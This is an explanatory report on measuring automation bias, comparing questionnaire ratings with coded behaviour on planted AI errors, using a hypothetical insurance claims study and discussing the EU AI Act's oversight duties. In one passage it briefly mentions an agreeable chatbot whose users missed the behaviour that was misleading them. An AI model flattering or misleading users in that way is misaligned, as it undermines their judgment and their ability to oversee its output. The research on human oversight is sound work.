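Some studies offer more support for self-report. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers judged an AI system that checked factual claims. For each of eight claims, they saw the system's verdict and its degree of certainty, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents.

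We would expect this pattern if trust reduces checking. However, participants identified for themselves which information they had used, so the comparison may partly be between two self-reports. The choice they faced is also unusually close to a question about trust. Warren and colleagues first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but people in an early test often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead had participants judge whether to rely on the system. A trust rating should predict that decision better than it predicts whether someone judges a claim correctly.

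In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. Those with favourable attitudes to AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected than sceptical participants did. This is strong evidence that attitudes and over-reliance can be related, but weaker evidence that an attitude questionnaire can identify which individuals will over-rely, because in a sample that large even a correlation of 0.04 would be statistically significant.

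General personality questionnaires may also help a little. Jones and colleagues used a scale of susceptibility to persuasion in their first three experiments. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the assistant changed people's minds. Across all three combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher were about four percentage points more likely to be persuaded. Most of this difference came from questions about whether people enjoy thinking hard, and those who did were harder to persuade. People's ratings of their own expertise did not predict resistance, although those who claimed more expertise answered more questions correctly at the start.

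The correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 between trust and compliance mentioned at the beginning are much higher than the 0.25 in the student task. Compliance was mostly useful in the study with the higher correlations, and trust may predict reliance better when people can see that the advice is good. The two tasks are too different for this comparison to establish that.

### Which designs lead to agreement

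Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate comparisons between conditions from comparisons between people:

| What differs | Self-report | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's record, with feedback on each answer | Lower ratings for the worse aid | People follow the worse aid less |
| The aid's record, without feedback | Small differences, on some questions only | No clear difference on the final question |
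| Whether people answer before seeing the advice | No overall change in trust | People accept more wrong advice |
| The person, in the student task | Some people trust more | They follow the AI slightly more |

The two measures agree best when participants can see what has changed and are asked about it. Feedback that shows participants the aid is poor can change both their ratings and their choices. Changing whether they answer before or after seeing advice gives them no new evidence about the aid's quality, so they have no particular reason to trust it more or less, even if the new order makes them easier to mislead.

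Agreement also depends on how closely the question matches the behaviour. Willingness to follow an adviser predicted following it better than estimates of its errors did, and current workload predicted compliance with prompts better than trust did. The driving study's question about responsibility was much broader than its count of takeovers, so its results give little indication of whether a narrower question, such as how much the driver influenced the car's path, would have agreed with the simulator's records.

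Comparisons between people have produced weaker and less consistent results. Many count all the advice a person followed, including correct advice. To measure automation bias, an evaluator needs the correlation between people's ratings and how often they followed wrong advice, so the annotation study is more relevant than the larger body of research on trust and use. However, that study measured attitudes to AI rather than felt control or responsibility.

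The claims study could test whether felt control and responsibility were related to the number of errors people followed, but 60 participants would be too few to compare individuals reliably. If the true correlation were about as strong as the one between trust and agreement in the student task, there would be only about an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require roughly 120 participants.

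## Why self-report and coded behaviour diverge

Questionnaire answers often correlate weakly with behaviour throughout psychology. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) argue that this is because many behavioural measures are unreliable and because answering questions about oneself involves different mental processes from performing a task. They cite average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The correlation of 0.25 between trust and agreement in the student task was fairly high by comparison.

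The measures can also diverge because of what participants remember, the conditions they work under, and how researchers question and observe them. These causes often occur together, and each needs its own check.

### Noise in the scores

A participant in the claims study who follows three of the five wrong recommendations might have followed one or four of a different five. Her questionnaire score would also change a little if she answered again. This random variation makes two scores correlate less strongly than the tendencies behind them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect more than a century ago:

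expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavioural score)

Suppose the true correlation between a questionnaire score and over-reliance is 0.50, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, and the score from five planted errors has a reliability of 0.40. The expected observed correlation is then 0.50 × √(0.85 × 0.40), or about 0.29. With 60 participants, an observed correlation of 0.29 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.51, which barely excludes zero.

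More planted errors would help. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a test that is n times as long:

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

Twenty errors are four times as many as five, so the new reliability is 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73.

| Planted errors | Reliability of the behavioural score | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
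| 10 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| No noise in the behavioural score | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Even a perfect behavioural score would not give 0.50, because the questionnaire also has some noise. Reliability also improved with more trials in real data from *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, in which more than 250 people completed a set of tasks over several days.

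With twenty errors, however, each participant has to decide 80 claims if the aid is to stay right on three quarters of them. The formula also assumes that the extra errors resemble the first five and that a person's tendency to follow them stays the same.

That last assumption may be too optimistic for advice-taking. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 healthy people predict the results of a lottery with advice from videos of a person who was sometimes misleading. Each participant completed 153 trials and repeated the task two weeks later. The test-retest reliability of how often they followed the advice was below 0.5, despite the large number of trials. One session used a brain scanner and the other used electrodes on the head, which may have added some variation. But Karvelis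 and colleagues also suspect that people's states change between sessions. If so, including more errors in a single session would show much more about how someone behaved that day than about how she usually behaves.

Researchers can check for noise by splitting the planted errors into two halves and seeing whether the same people do badly on both, or by bringing participants back for a second session. Once they know the reliabilities, they can use Spearman's formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. In the example, this raises the correlation from 0.29 to 0.50. It also widens the interval, which then runs from 0.07 to 0.87, so researchers still need more data for a precise estimate.

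Noise explains only some weak correlations. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) corrected the correlations between several laboratory tests of impulse control for noise. The correlation between two tests of holding back a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90. Correlations between the other tests stayed within about 0.3 of zero, some positive and some negative. The correction showed that noise had hidden much of one strong relationship, but not that all the tests measured the same ability.

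### Tasks that make everyone behave alike

Reliability depends on how much people really differ as well as on noise:

reliability = real differences between people / (real differences between people + noise)

If real differences between people have a variance of 2 and noise has a variance of 3, reliability is 0.40. If the task makes people behave more alike and halves the variance of the real differences, reliability drops to 0.25 with no increase in noise. The expected correlation with the questionnaire then falls from 0.29 to 0.23, and probably lower, because a narrow range of behaviour usually weakens the true correlation too. In the claims study, this would happen if the errors were so obvious that nearly everyone caught them, or so well hidden that nearly everyone missed them.

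Hedge and colleagues describe a paradox in which the uniform responses that make a task good for experiments also make it less reliable for measuring differences between people. When a researcher compares two conditions, differences between people make the effect harder to detect. In the Stroop task, for example, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. A large replication project reproduced this effect in every attempt. But when Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of students three weeks apart, the size of each person's delay had a reliability of only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other.

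In another of their tasks, students reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it. In the first group, response times when the arrows matched had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.74. The extra time students needed when the arrows conflicted had a smaller typical error, 15 milliseconds, but its reliability was only 0.40 because students differed much less on this measure. Across all seven tasks, the effects of interest had reliabilities between 0 and 0.82, while the scales of an impulsivity questionnaire ranged from 0.70 to 0.91.

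The extra time is a difference between two scores, and such differences are often less reliable than the scores themselves. Some measures of reliance are also differences. The face-recognition study described at the beginning, for example, scored people by how much their accuracy improved with the system. Low reliability may be another reason that score did not correlate with trust.

An experiment that shows strong automation bias can be a poor test of differences between individuals. If a planted error misleads 95% of participants, researchers learn something important about the aid but almost nothing about which people are more easily misled. They can check for this problem by plotting how many errors each participant followed. If nearly everyone has the same score, they should run a pilot study with moderately difficult errors before concluding that the questionnaire has failed.

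Better tasks can reduce the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* adjusted tasks like these so that people had to process the conflicting information more. Two of the new versions measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials each, but most studies of over-reliance can offer far fewer than 100.

Noise also affects comparisons between groups, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out in response to papers that claim otherwise. Suppose experienced and new claims handlers differ by half a standard deviation in their true tendency to over-rely. With a reliability of 0.40, their scores would differ by only about 0.32 standard deviations (0.50 × √0.40), because noise widens the spread within each group. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that experience makes no difference.

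### Differences between people and changes in one person

A correlation across participants shows whether people who trust the aid more also follow more of its errors, but not whether the same person follows more errors when her trust is higher. For example, every claims handler might check less as her trust grows during the week, while new handlers, who trust the aid most, are also the most careful. Trust would then predict changes in each handler's checking, but not which handlers over-rely.

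Dang and colleagues give an example from research on snacking. Participants repeatedly did a task that required them to respond to some signals and hold back on others. When a participant did worse than usual, she tended to eat more snacks in the following hour. But people who generally did worse did not eat more snacks than the others.

Pooling experimental conditions can also mislead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which self-reported and actual reliance had a correlation of 0.43 when the conditions were pooled, but negative correlations within all three conditions. Such a reversal would require very large differences between the conditions, so an error in the signs seems at least as likely as a real reversal.

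Researchers need several ratings from each person to separate the two kinds of relationship. The claims study has only one, at the end. If participants gave a rating after every five claims, the researchers could compare each person's average rating with other people's, and each rating with that person's own average. They would also need enough planted errors in every set of five claims, which makes this check difficult to run.

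### Questions that do not match the behaviour

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same action, object, situation and time, which is known as the compatibility principle. The questionnaire item "I trust AI" differs in all four respects from accepting a particular aid's recommendation on claim 14, late in a session, without opening the policy. Someone can agree with the item because she likes her phone's translation app and still check every insurance claim.

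Researchers can fix the mismatch by asking a narrower question, such as whether the participant would accept this aid's recommendation on a claim like the last one without opening the file. Or they can keep the general question and observe many acts with different aids on different days, so that the peculiarities of one claim matter less.

Even questions about the same AI system can differ in how well they match behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision, talked to an AI and then decided again. The researchers measured several dimensions of trust, but only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision after adjustment for the first. The relationship was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21) and only just statistically significant. A score averaged over all the dimensions might have missed it.

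Questionnaire items are also often more specific than the general tendency a task is supposed to measure, according to *Same same, but different*, a study of three tests of cognitive bias. An item about checking automation during a busy shift might correlate poorly with a compliance rate that covers a whole day, including the quiet hours.

Self-report and coded behaviour often diverge because they cover different periods. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* notes that even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers a much longer period than one laboratory session. Dang and colleagues note that tasks usually encourage people to do their best, whereas questionnaires ask what they usually do. A claims handler might open every file during a study and truthfully report that she rarely does so at work. Her questionnaire would then suggest more over-reliance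 than her coded behaviour, and it would be the better guide to her everyday work.

Some evidence suggests that questionnaires can have this advantage. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task did in French schools in low-income areas. Teachers' questionnaires about their students correlated most strongly with behaviour and school results, although researchers had considered this method the worst. The teachers were outside observers, like third raters, but had presumably watched the students for much longer than any task lasted. A third rater who sees one session of 20 claims has far less behaviour to judge from.

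Researchers can test for mismatch by randomly assigning participants to answer either the general question or the specific one. If the specific question predicts over-reliance much better, the wording caused part of the gap between self-report and coded behaviour.

### What people can know about themselves

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. When asked for a reason, they give one that sounds plausible, much as an onlooker would. In one demonstration, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Similarly, a participant who accepted the aid's recommendation might say the file supported it, because that is a sensible reason for accepting a recommendation.

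Critics have questioned how much such demonstrations prove. The shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and settled on the last pair because nothing later displaced it. Position would then matter only because it set the order of inspection, and "I liked this pair best by the end" would be a fairly accurate report. Other critics pointed out that many of the effects appeared only when researchers compared groups, and a participant who has seen one condition can't know how she would have acted in another. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon also argued that people can report what they are attending to at the time, even when they can't explain what caused their behaviour.

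In the claims study, a participant can probably report that she opened the policy and noticed a date. She may not be able to tell whether the aid's recommendation changed how she read the policy, because she never saw that claim without the recommendation. Questions about her influence on the decisions are therefore much harder for her to answer accurately than questions about her actions.

People can also misjudge how well they monitor their own thinking. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* compared self-ratings with performance on reasoning and perception tasks. The eight self-rating questions had an alpha of 0.86, so people answered them consistently. But those who rated themselves as better monitors tended to be worse at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones on the reasoning task. Another set of measures, based on signal detection, showed no relationship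 with the ratings. The tasks didn't involve an AI aid, but deciding whether to check an aid probably requires similar judgments about one's own knowledge.

People can misjudge how much control they have even in a simple physical task. *Impaired sense of agency in functional movement disorders* reports an experiment that varied how much control people had through a data glove. Patients with 50% or 75% control tended to report more control than they had, as healthy volunteers had done in the team's earlier work. A participant in the claims study may likewise overestimate her control when the aid has largely determined her decisions.

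Researchers can check what participants know about their own actions by asking about things the log records, such as how many of the 20 files they opened. Researchers can check beliefs about the aid's influence only at the group level, by comparing how often aided participants think the aid misled them with how many more errors the aided group made than the unaided group.

#### Memory and self-presentation

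The pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of an engine fire had reconstructed the event in a way that made sense of their decision. Smaller memory errors are probably more common. A participant who carefully read three difficult files may remember those best and assume that she read the other 17 just as carefully.

The researchers could ask some participants about a claim immediately and others at the end of the session. If the immediate answers match the log and the later ones do not, memory explains the discrepancy. If neither set matches the log, participants may not have noticed what they were doing or may not want to admit it.

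Self-presentation, the attempt to make a good impression, can raise or lower questionnaire ratings. An employee who thinks her manager will read the questionnaire has a reason to claim that she checked every file and felt fully responsible. If a wrong payment has already come to light, she may instead emphasise how little control she had.

Researchers can test for this by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that their employer will never see individual answers, if that is true. They can still match the answers to the recordings through a code number. They can also tell some participants, before they answer, that the researchers will compare their answers with the log. This warning should reduce deliberate exaggeration but have little effect on sincere false memories.

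### Workload and convenience

Like the Canadian judges and lawyers in the survey mentioned earlier, people may rely on an aid they don't trust. Workload can be one reason. A claims handler with 80 cases to finish by five o'clock may know that the aid is often wrong and still accept most of its recommendations. Her low trust rating and high compliance score would both be accurate.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern among eight graduate students in computer science. In interviews of about an hour, the students compared human-written and AI-written explanations of electrical engineering, some of which were wrong. They first saw the explanations without labels, then with correct and swapped labels in varying order. For each pair, they chose the explanation they preferred and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

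The students considered teaching assistants more competent than AI but avoided asking them for help because they did not want to be a bother or look stupid. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it anyway because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called it "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on social factors and convenience, and that the two may operate independently. The students' accounts make this explanation plausible. Making an AI's answers more trustworthy might not change how often such students use them.

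However, the evidence for independence is weak. The study had only eight students, and the researchers inferred reliance from what the students said they did and preferred. Frequent use is also different from over-reliance. The comparisons included wrong explanations, so the researchers could have counted how often each student preferred a wrong explanation from an AI, but they report no such figures. The explanation for why behaviour departs from attitudes comes from people's accounts of their own motives, the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson doubted.

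*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. This can happen even when they have no strong view of the system. A claims handler who already suspects fraud may therefore accept an AI's recommendation to reject the claim without noticing that the AI has misread the policy. A general trust rating would not reveal this, because she might have checked carefully if the AI had recommended payment.

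An experiment can test the role of convenience. Participants could check the policy with one click for a random half of the claims, and with a search that takes a minute for the other half. They use the same aid throughout, so their general trust in it can't explain a difference between the two halves. If they follow many more of the aid's errors when checking takes a minute, the inconvenience of checking is a cause of their over-reliance, whatever they say about trust.

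### Questions that change behaviour

Asking participants about the aid can also create a gap between self-report and coded behaviour, because the question may prompt them to check the aid more. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether answering questions about trust affects behaviour. With an AI's recommendations, 149 participants judged patterns in pictures known as Kandinsky Figures. Some answered a trust questionnaire before the first block of pictures and others only before the second, so the researchers could compare people who had already answered questions about trust with people who had not. Within each group, some received a short questionnaire and others a long one. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the AI and how long they took.

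Schrills and colleagues found no effect of the questionnaire on behaviour. Correlations between trust and dependence on the AI were "notably low", and participants' dependence matched how reliable they had been told the AI was. The researchers therefore question whether trust is a good general predictor of dependence, especially compared with what people know about a system's reliability.

This is reassuring for researchers who want to ask about trust during a study, but the experiment had only about 75 people in each half of the comparison. It would probably have detected a difference of half a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a small one. The questions were also about trust, and asking "Was this decision your own?" after every claim could be a much stronger hint to check the file.

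If the claims researchers wanted to ask questions before the end of the session, they could copy Schrills and colleagues' design and give half the participants the questions before the first claim and the other half after the last one.

Randomising when participants answer the questionnaire would also show whether their behaviour changes their answers. A participant who has just accepted 17 recommendations may conclude that she trusts the aid, which would make the two measures agree more closely than if she had answered at the start of the session.

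### Being watched

People who know they are being recorded may work more carefully than usual. A participant might open every file because of the camera but answer the questionnaire with her ordinary work in mind. She would then report more over-reliance than the raters see.

An observer's presence may also add measurement noise, since some people become more careful and others become nervous and make mistakes. Dang and colleagues list other people's presence, the participant's mood, and the noise and lighting in the room among the circumstances that make behavioural measures less reliable.

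In a workplace, researchers could compare logs from recorded and unrecorded days if employees have agreed to the use of both. If handlers open fewer files on unrecorded days, the coded sessions underestimate over-reliance in normal work. A laboratory has no unrecorded days, but researchers can check whether participants become less careful as they get used to the camera.

### Errors by the raters

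*A meta-analysis on the relationship between subjective cognitive failures* warns that researchers often blame self-reports for a gap that the supposedly objective measure may have helped to cause. When questionnaire ratings and behavioural codes disagree, the coding may therefore be partly responsible, even though the coder has no stake in looking good.

Random coding errors weaken correlations in the same way as other noise. Suppose the researchers score how often each participant accepted a wrong recommendation without opening the file, and that this score has a reliability of 0.40 with perfect coding. If only 80% of the variance in the coded scores reflects what participants did, reliability falls to 0.32, and the expected correlation with the questionnaire falls from 0.29 to 0.26. The loss is small because a score based on five planted errors is already noisy.

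Systematic errors are more serious, and kappa can miss them because both raters may make the same mistake. For example, both may read a motive into an act. A participant who accepts a recommendation after four seconds may be careless, but she may also have recognised a type of claim that she handles every day. If the codebook has a category called "blind trust", two raters could both choose it for her. If she then reports that she made her own decision, the apparent gap between her report and her coded behaviour comes from the category. With a category such as "accepted without opening the file", raters could record the same click without guessing her state of mind.

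Raters who know the outcome may also judge a brief look at the policy more harshly when a wrong payment followed. The participant would then truthfully report that she checked the file, but the raters would code that she had not.

To test whether raters judge by results, the researchers could prepare two versions of the same recordings, one that stops before the decision and one that shows whether it was correct, and have different raters code each version. If the raters who know the outcome find less checking on the wrong decisions than the other raters do, they are judging by results. The researchers could also use the log to check whether a five-second opening received different codes on different claims.

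Outside observers' judgments of responsibility are even more open to such errors. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, the observers' ratings differed from the actors' own.

### Poor self-knowledge or two different constructs

Even after allowing for noise, mismatched questions and rater errors, researchers may find people who report being fully in control but follow most of the aid's errors. Some would say these people lack self-knowledge. Others would say that feeling in control and catching errors are different things, so there was never any reason to expect them to agree.

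Research on self-control gives the second view considerable support. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reviews evidence that poor measurement does not fully explain the weak correlations between ratings and tasks. It concludes that the two seem to assess different aspects of control, which differ along six main dimensions. Friedman and Banich (2019), in *Questionnaires and task-based measures assess different aspects of self-regulation*, dispute the claim that surveys are better than tasks for studying individual differences, and argue that researchers need both.

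Dang and colleagues point out that some behavioural measures are reliable but still correlate poorly with self-report. For example, people with strong narcissistic or psychopathic traits do about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but describe themselves as less empathetic. Dang and colleagues suggest that such people can empathise but are not inclined to. The test measures ability and the questionnaire measures inclination, so neither is wrong.

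In the claims study, participants may have felt in control because they could reject a recommendation, whereas the codes record how they used that power.

Treating every gap between self-report and coded behaviour as evidence of two constructs would mean that no questionnaire answer could be wrong. The pilots were wrong about the engine fire when they remembered signs that had never appeared. Most users of the agreeable chatbot also missed the behaviour that was misleading them. A user in that position who reports that the AI had little influence on her work is making a causal claim that may be false.

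How to interpret a gap between self-report and coded behaviour depends on what the participant says she did. Suppose she rates her control at 6 out of 7, but the log shows that she opened only two of the 20 files. If she says she opened two, she knows what she did, and her rating is about something other than checking. If she says she opened 15, she is either mistaken or not being honest. If she says she opened two but would have made the same decisions without the aid, the unaided group's results can show whether that is likely.

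A correlation alone can't separate these cases. If every participant claimed to have opened five more files than she did, the claims and the log would correlate perfectly, even though every claim was wrong. The researchers also need to compare the claimed numbers with the logged ones. They can do this for files opened but not for felt control, because the log has no number that a rating of 6 on a seven-point scale should match.

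## Using both measures to evaluate a human-AI system

Suppose the insurer is deciding whether its staff should use the aid on real claims. Its first concern is whether they would catch the aid's mistakes, and the best evidence for this is their behaviour on planted errors. The questionnaire helps with other things the insurer needs to know, such as whether handlers accept the aid, how much strain it causes them and whether they are willing to take responsibility for decisions they make with it. Strain matters because handlers who catch every error but feel overwhelmed may not stay that accurate for long.

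Neither measure can replace the other. A fall in reported trust after an obvious mistake by the aid does not necessarily mean that people have become more careful. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, found that drops in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance. According to the review, researchers have studied attitudes more often than they have measured reliance after a system got worse, so it is unclear how common this mismatch is. Likewise, a low over-reliance rate doesn't show that handlers would take responsibility for a wrong decision.

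### Reading the four combinations

An evaluator who uses both measures needs to decide in advance what counts as a high score. In the claims study, she might call felt control and responsibility high if the average ratings are at least 5 out of 7, and over-reliance high if the excess over the unaided group is at least 20 percentage points. These limits are a matter of judgment, and a hospital would probably set a lower one for over-reliance. They suit groups, such as everyone who uses one version of the aid, but not individuals, because a single claim changes one person's over-reliance score by 20 percentage points.

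Each combination has at least two plausible explanations, and they call for different remedies:

| Felt control and responsibility | Over-reliance | Possible explanation | Rival explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Handlers have an illusion of control | The errors were too hard to detect | Make the evidence easier to see |
| High | Low | Handlers check carefully | They check carefully only during a test | Plant a few errors in ordinary work |
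| Low | High | Handlers leave decisions to the aid | Workload or rules keep them from overruling it | Give some handlers more time and others more authority |
| Low | Low | The software makes handlers check | Handlers check by choice but doubt their influence | Remove the compulsory check from some claims |

Handlers who feel in charge while following most of the aid's errors may be wrong about how much they decide. But if nobody could have detected the errors, following them was not over-reliance. The unaided group in the claims study gets only one of the five claims wrong, so people can find the evidence when they work alone. The aid's screen might still make that evidence harder to find, for example by covering the policy dates.

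To test this, the evaluator could highlight the lapsed date inside the policy tab for a random half of the handlers. The highlight should not be on the main screen, where it would also help handlers who never look at the files. If the handlers with the highlight accept far fewer wrong recommendations than the other half, many handlers had been opening the policy and overlooking the date. If the highlight makes little difference, most handlers either never opened the policy or followed the aid regardless of what the policy contained, and the evaluator can tell which from the raters' codes. An illusion of control then becomes more likely, provided that the questionnaire covered the aid's influence and not just the handler's ability to reject a recommendation.

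Most evaluators hope to find high felt control and low over-reliance, so they may not examine that result closely enough. Handlers who reject nearly everything would also have low over-reliance, so evaluators need to check whether handlers accept correct recommendations too. Even careful handlers may be careful only because they know about the study. With the staff's agreement, the insurer could plant a few errors in an ordinary month's work and stop any wrong payments before they go out. If handlers still catch the errors, they are probably careful outside the study too.

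When felt control is low and over-reliance is high, some handlers may be like Amira, who let the aid decide although she could have overruled it. Others may have had no time to check, or needed a supervisor's approval for every rejection. The evaluator could randomly assign handlers to three groups, giving the first more time per claim, letting the second reject recommendations without approval, and changing nothing for the third. If only the first group improves, the insurer should reduce the workload. If neither of the first two groups improves, the handlers' habits or skills are a more likely cause.

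Low ratings with low over-reliance are easy to ignore because few errors get through. Perhaps the software won't let a handler accept a recommendation until she has opened the policy, and she feels that she is only following its steps. The evaluator could remove this requirement from a random fifth of the claims. If handlers follow more errors on those claims, the requirement was preventing much of the over-reliance and the insurer should keep it. If they don't, they are checking by choice, and their low ratings may reflect strain or never hearing what becomes of their decisions.

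Control and responsibility may also differ, in which case the evaluator should interpret them separately. Handlers who feel high responsibility but low control deserve particular attention, because they expect to answer for outcomes they feel unable to change. Giving them authority to overrule the aid might solve that problem, but training them to check more carefully would not.

### Whether behaviour should be decisive

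When an insurer rejects a valid claim, the claimant loses money regardless of how the handler felt about the decision. This is a strong reason to decide from behaviour whether a system is safe to use. Handlers also can't report errors they never noticed. And a provider could improve its questionnaire ratings without helping anyone catch errors, by making users feel more involved, as participants in the balloon experiments did when they started the inflation themselves.

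Behavioural tests have weaknesses too. The task is often artificial, and the result could overstate or understate automation bias, because handlers may check less when no real claimant is at risk and more when a camera is running.

Real errors may also be too rare to study. If the aid is wrong on one claim in 200, then 60 handlers with 20 real claims each will meet only about six errors between them. Planting more errors solves this problem but makes handlers more watchful.

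With an aid that reliable, accepting recommendations without checking them may even be reasonable. Suppose checking a file takes five minutes and a wrong payment costs the insurer $400. Handlers would have to check 200 files to catch one error, which would take almost 17 hours and cost $500 at $30 an hour. A handler who accepts everything for this reason could follow all five planted errors, and she would then appear from her score to be the most biased person in the study. The calculation is different when the aid wrongly rejects a claim, because the claimant bears most of the loss and has not agreed to do so to save the insurer money.

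Behaviour seems to be the decisive measure of whether people catch errors, as long as the errors were detectable and the conditions resembled real work. Behaviour alone can't show whether relying on the aid was unreasonable, because that depends on how often the aid fails and how serious its mistakes are. It also can't show whether staff find the work tolerable.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

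The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, the organisations that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the current text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate.

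Article 14 therefore requires providers to make awareness possible, but does not directly require them to reduce automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this approach in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warning that providers may treat the duty as mere notification and add a paragraph about automation bias to the instructions. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a measure is effective without assessing its results. This reading is plausible, although a provider could reply that the specific wording requires it only to enable awareness.

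Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of automation bias. A provider can improve the interface and the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and trains the staff. Deployers have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include awareness of automation bias, at least where deployers control its causes.

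Enforcement would be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. A regulator would usually need many decisions and would have to know which answers were right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law does not treat a fixed percentage as decisive. If she accepts the selection, it is hard to tell whether she showed automation bias or made a defensible judgment.

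Pressure to prevent automation bias could also make people reject too much good advice. Providers might encourage this by adding statements of doubt to the system's output, and the resulting mistakes would harm deployers and the people affected by the decisions. An evaluator who measures only over-reliance would rate such a design favourably, which is another reason to report how many correct recommendations people reject.

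#### When the rules apply

Courts have had no chance to settle these questions, because Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements:

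- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. The National Law Review notes that the earlier date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that already fall under EU product rules, such as medical devices.

Under the amended Act, most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The amendment also weakened a separate duty that already applies. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but must take measures to help them develop that understanding.

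The delay gives standard-setters more time to say what effective oversight involves. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias.

#### Why an awareness questionnaire is not enough

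Suppose a provider surveys 200 recruiters after a training session, and 190 agree that they might rely too much on its hiring system. The survey shows that most of them understood the message, but not that they would notice when the system overrates an applicant who lacks a required qualification. Recruiters who know about automation bias can still miss it in a particular case, and some who have never heard of it may read every application. The survey is relevant to the narrow duty on awareness, but it cannot demonstrate effective oversight.

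A better test would be to plant errors in applications and compare recruiters who use the system with others who don't, under a normal workload. The errors should be clear-cut, such as a missing professional licence, since experts may disagree about fairness. The test would then provide little evidence of whether recruiters catch unfair recommendations, so the provider would need to assess that another way.

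Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators and standard-setters to find it too expensive for every high-risk system. A checklist based on current research would be cheaper. In a legal dispute, Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to review the conditions of oversight and look for signs of automation bias, such as very quick decisions. Experienced recruiters also decide familiar cases quickly, so timestamps are weaker evidence than a test with planted errors.

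EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even if the overseer knows about automation bias and has the power to decide. Measures of how far people depart from a system's output would be more relevant to this question than their ratings of their own control.

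### Telling recruiters about errors and responsibility

In 2023, *Check the box!* reported an experiment on whether instructions could reduce automation bias in hiring. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, acted as recruiters for two jobs. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by leaving the overview and opening an applicant's profile, which led to more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality.

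All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check the dashboard's ratings. Another group read that EU data protection law required them to check the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The researchers never asked those questions, and explained this afterwards.

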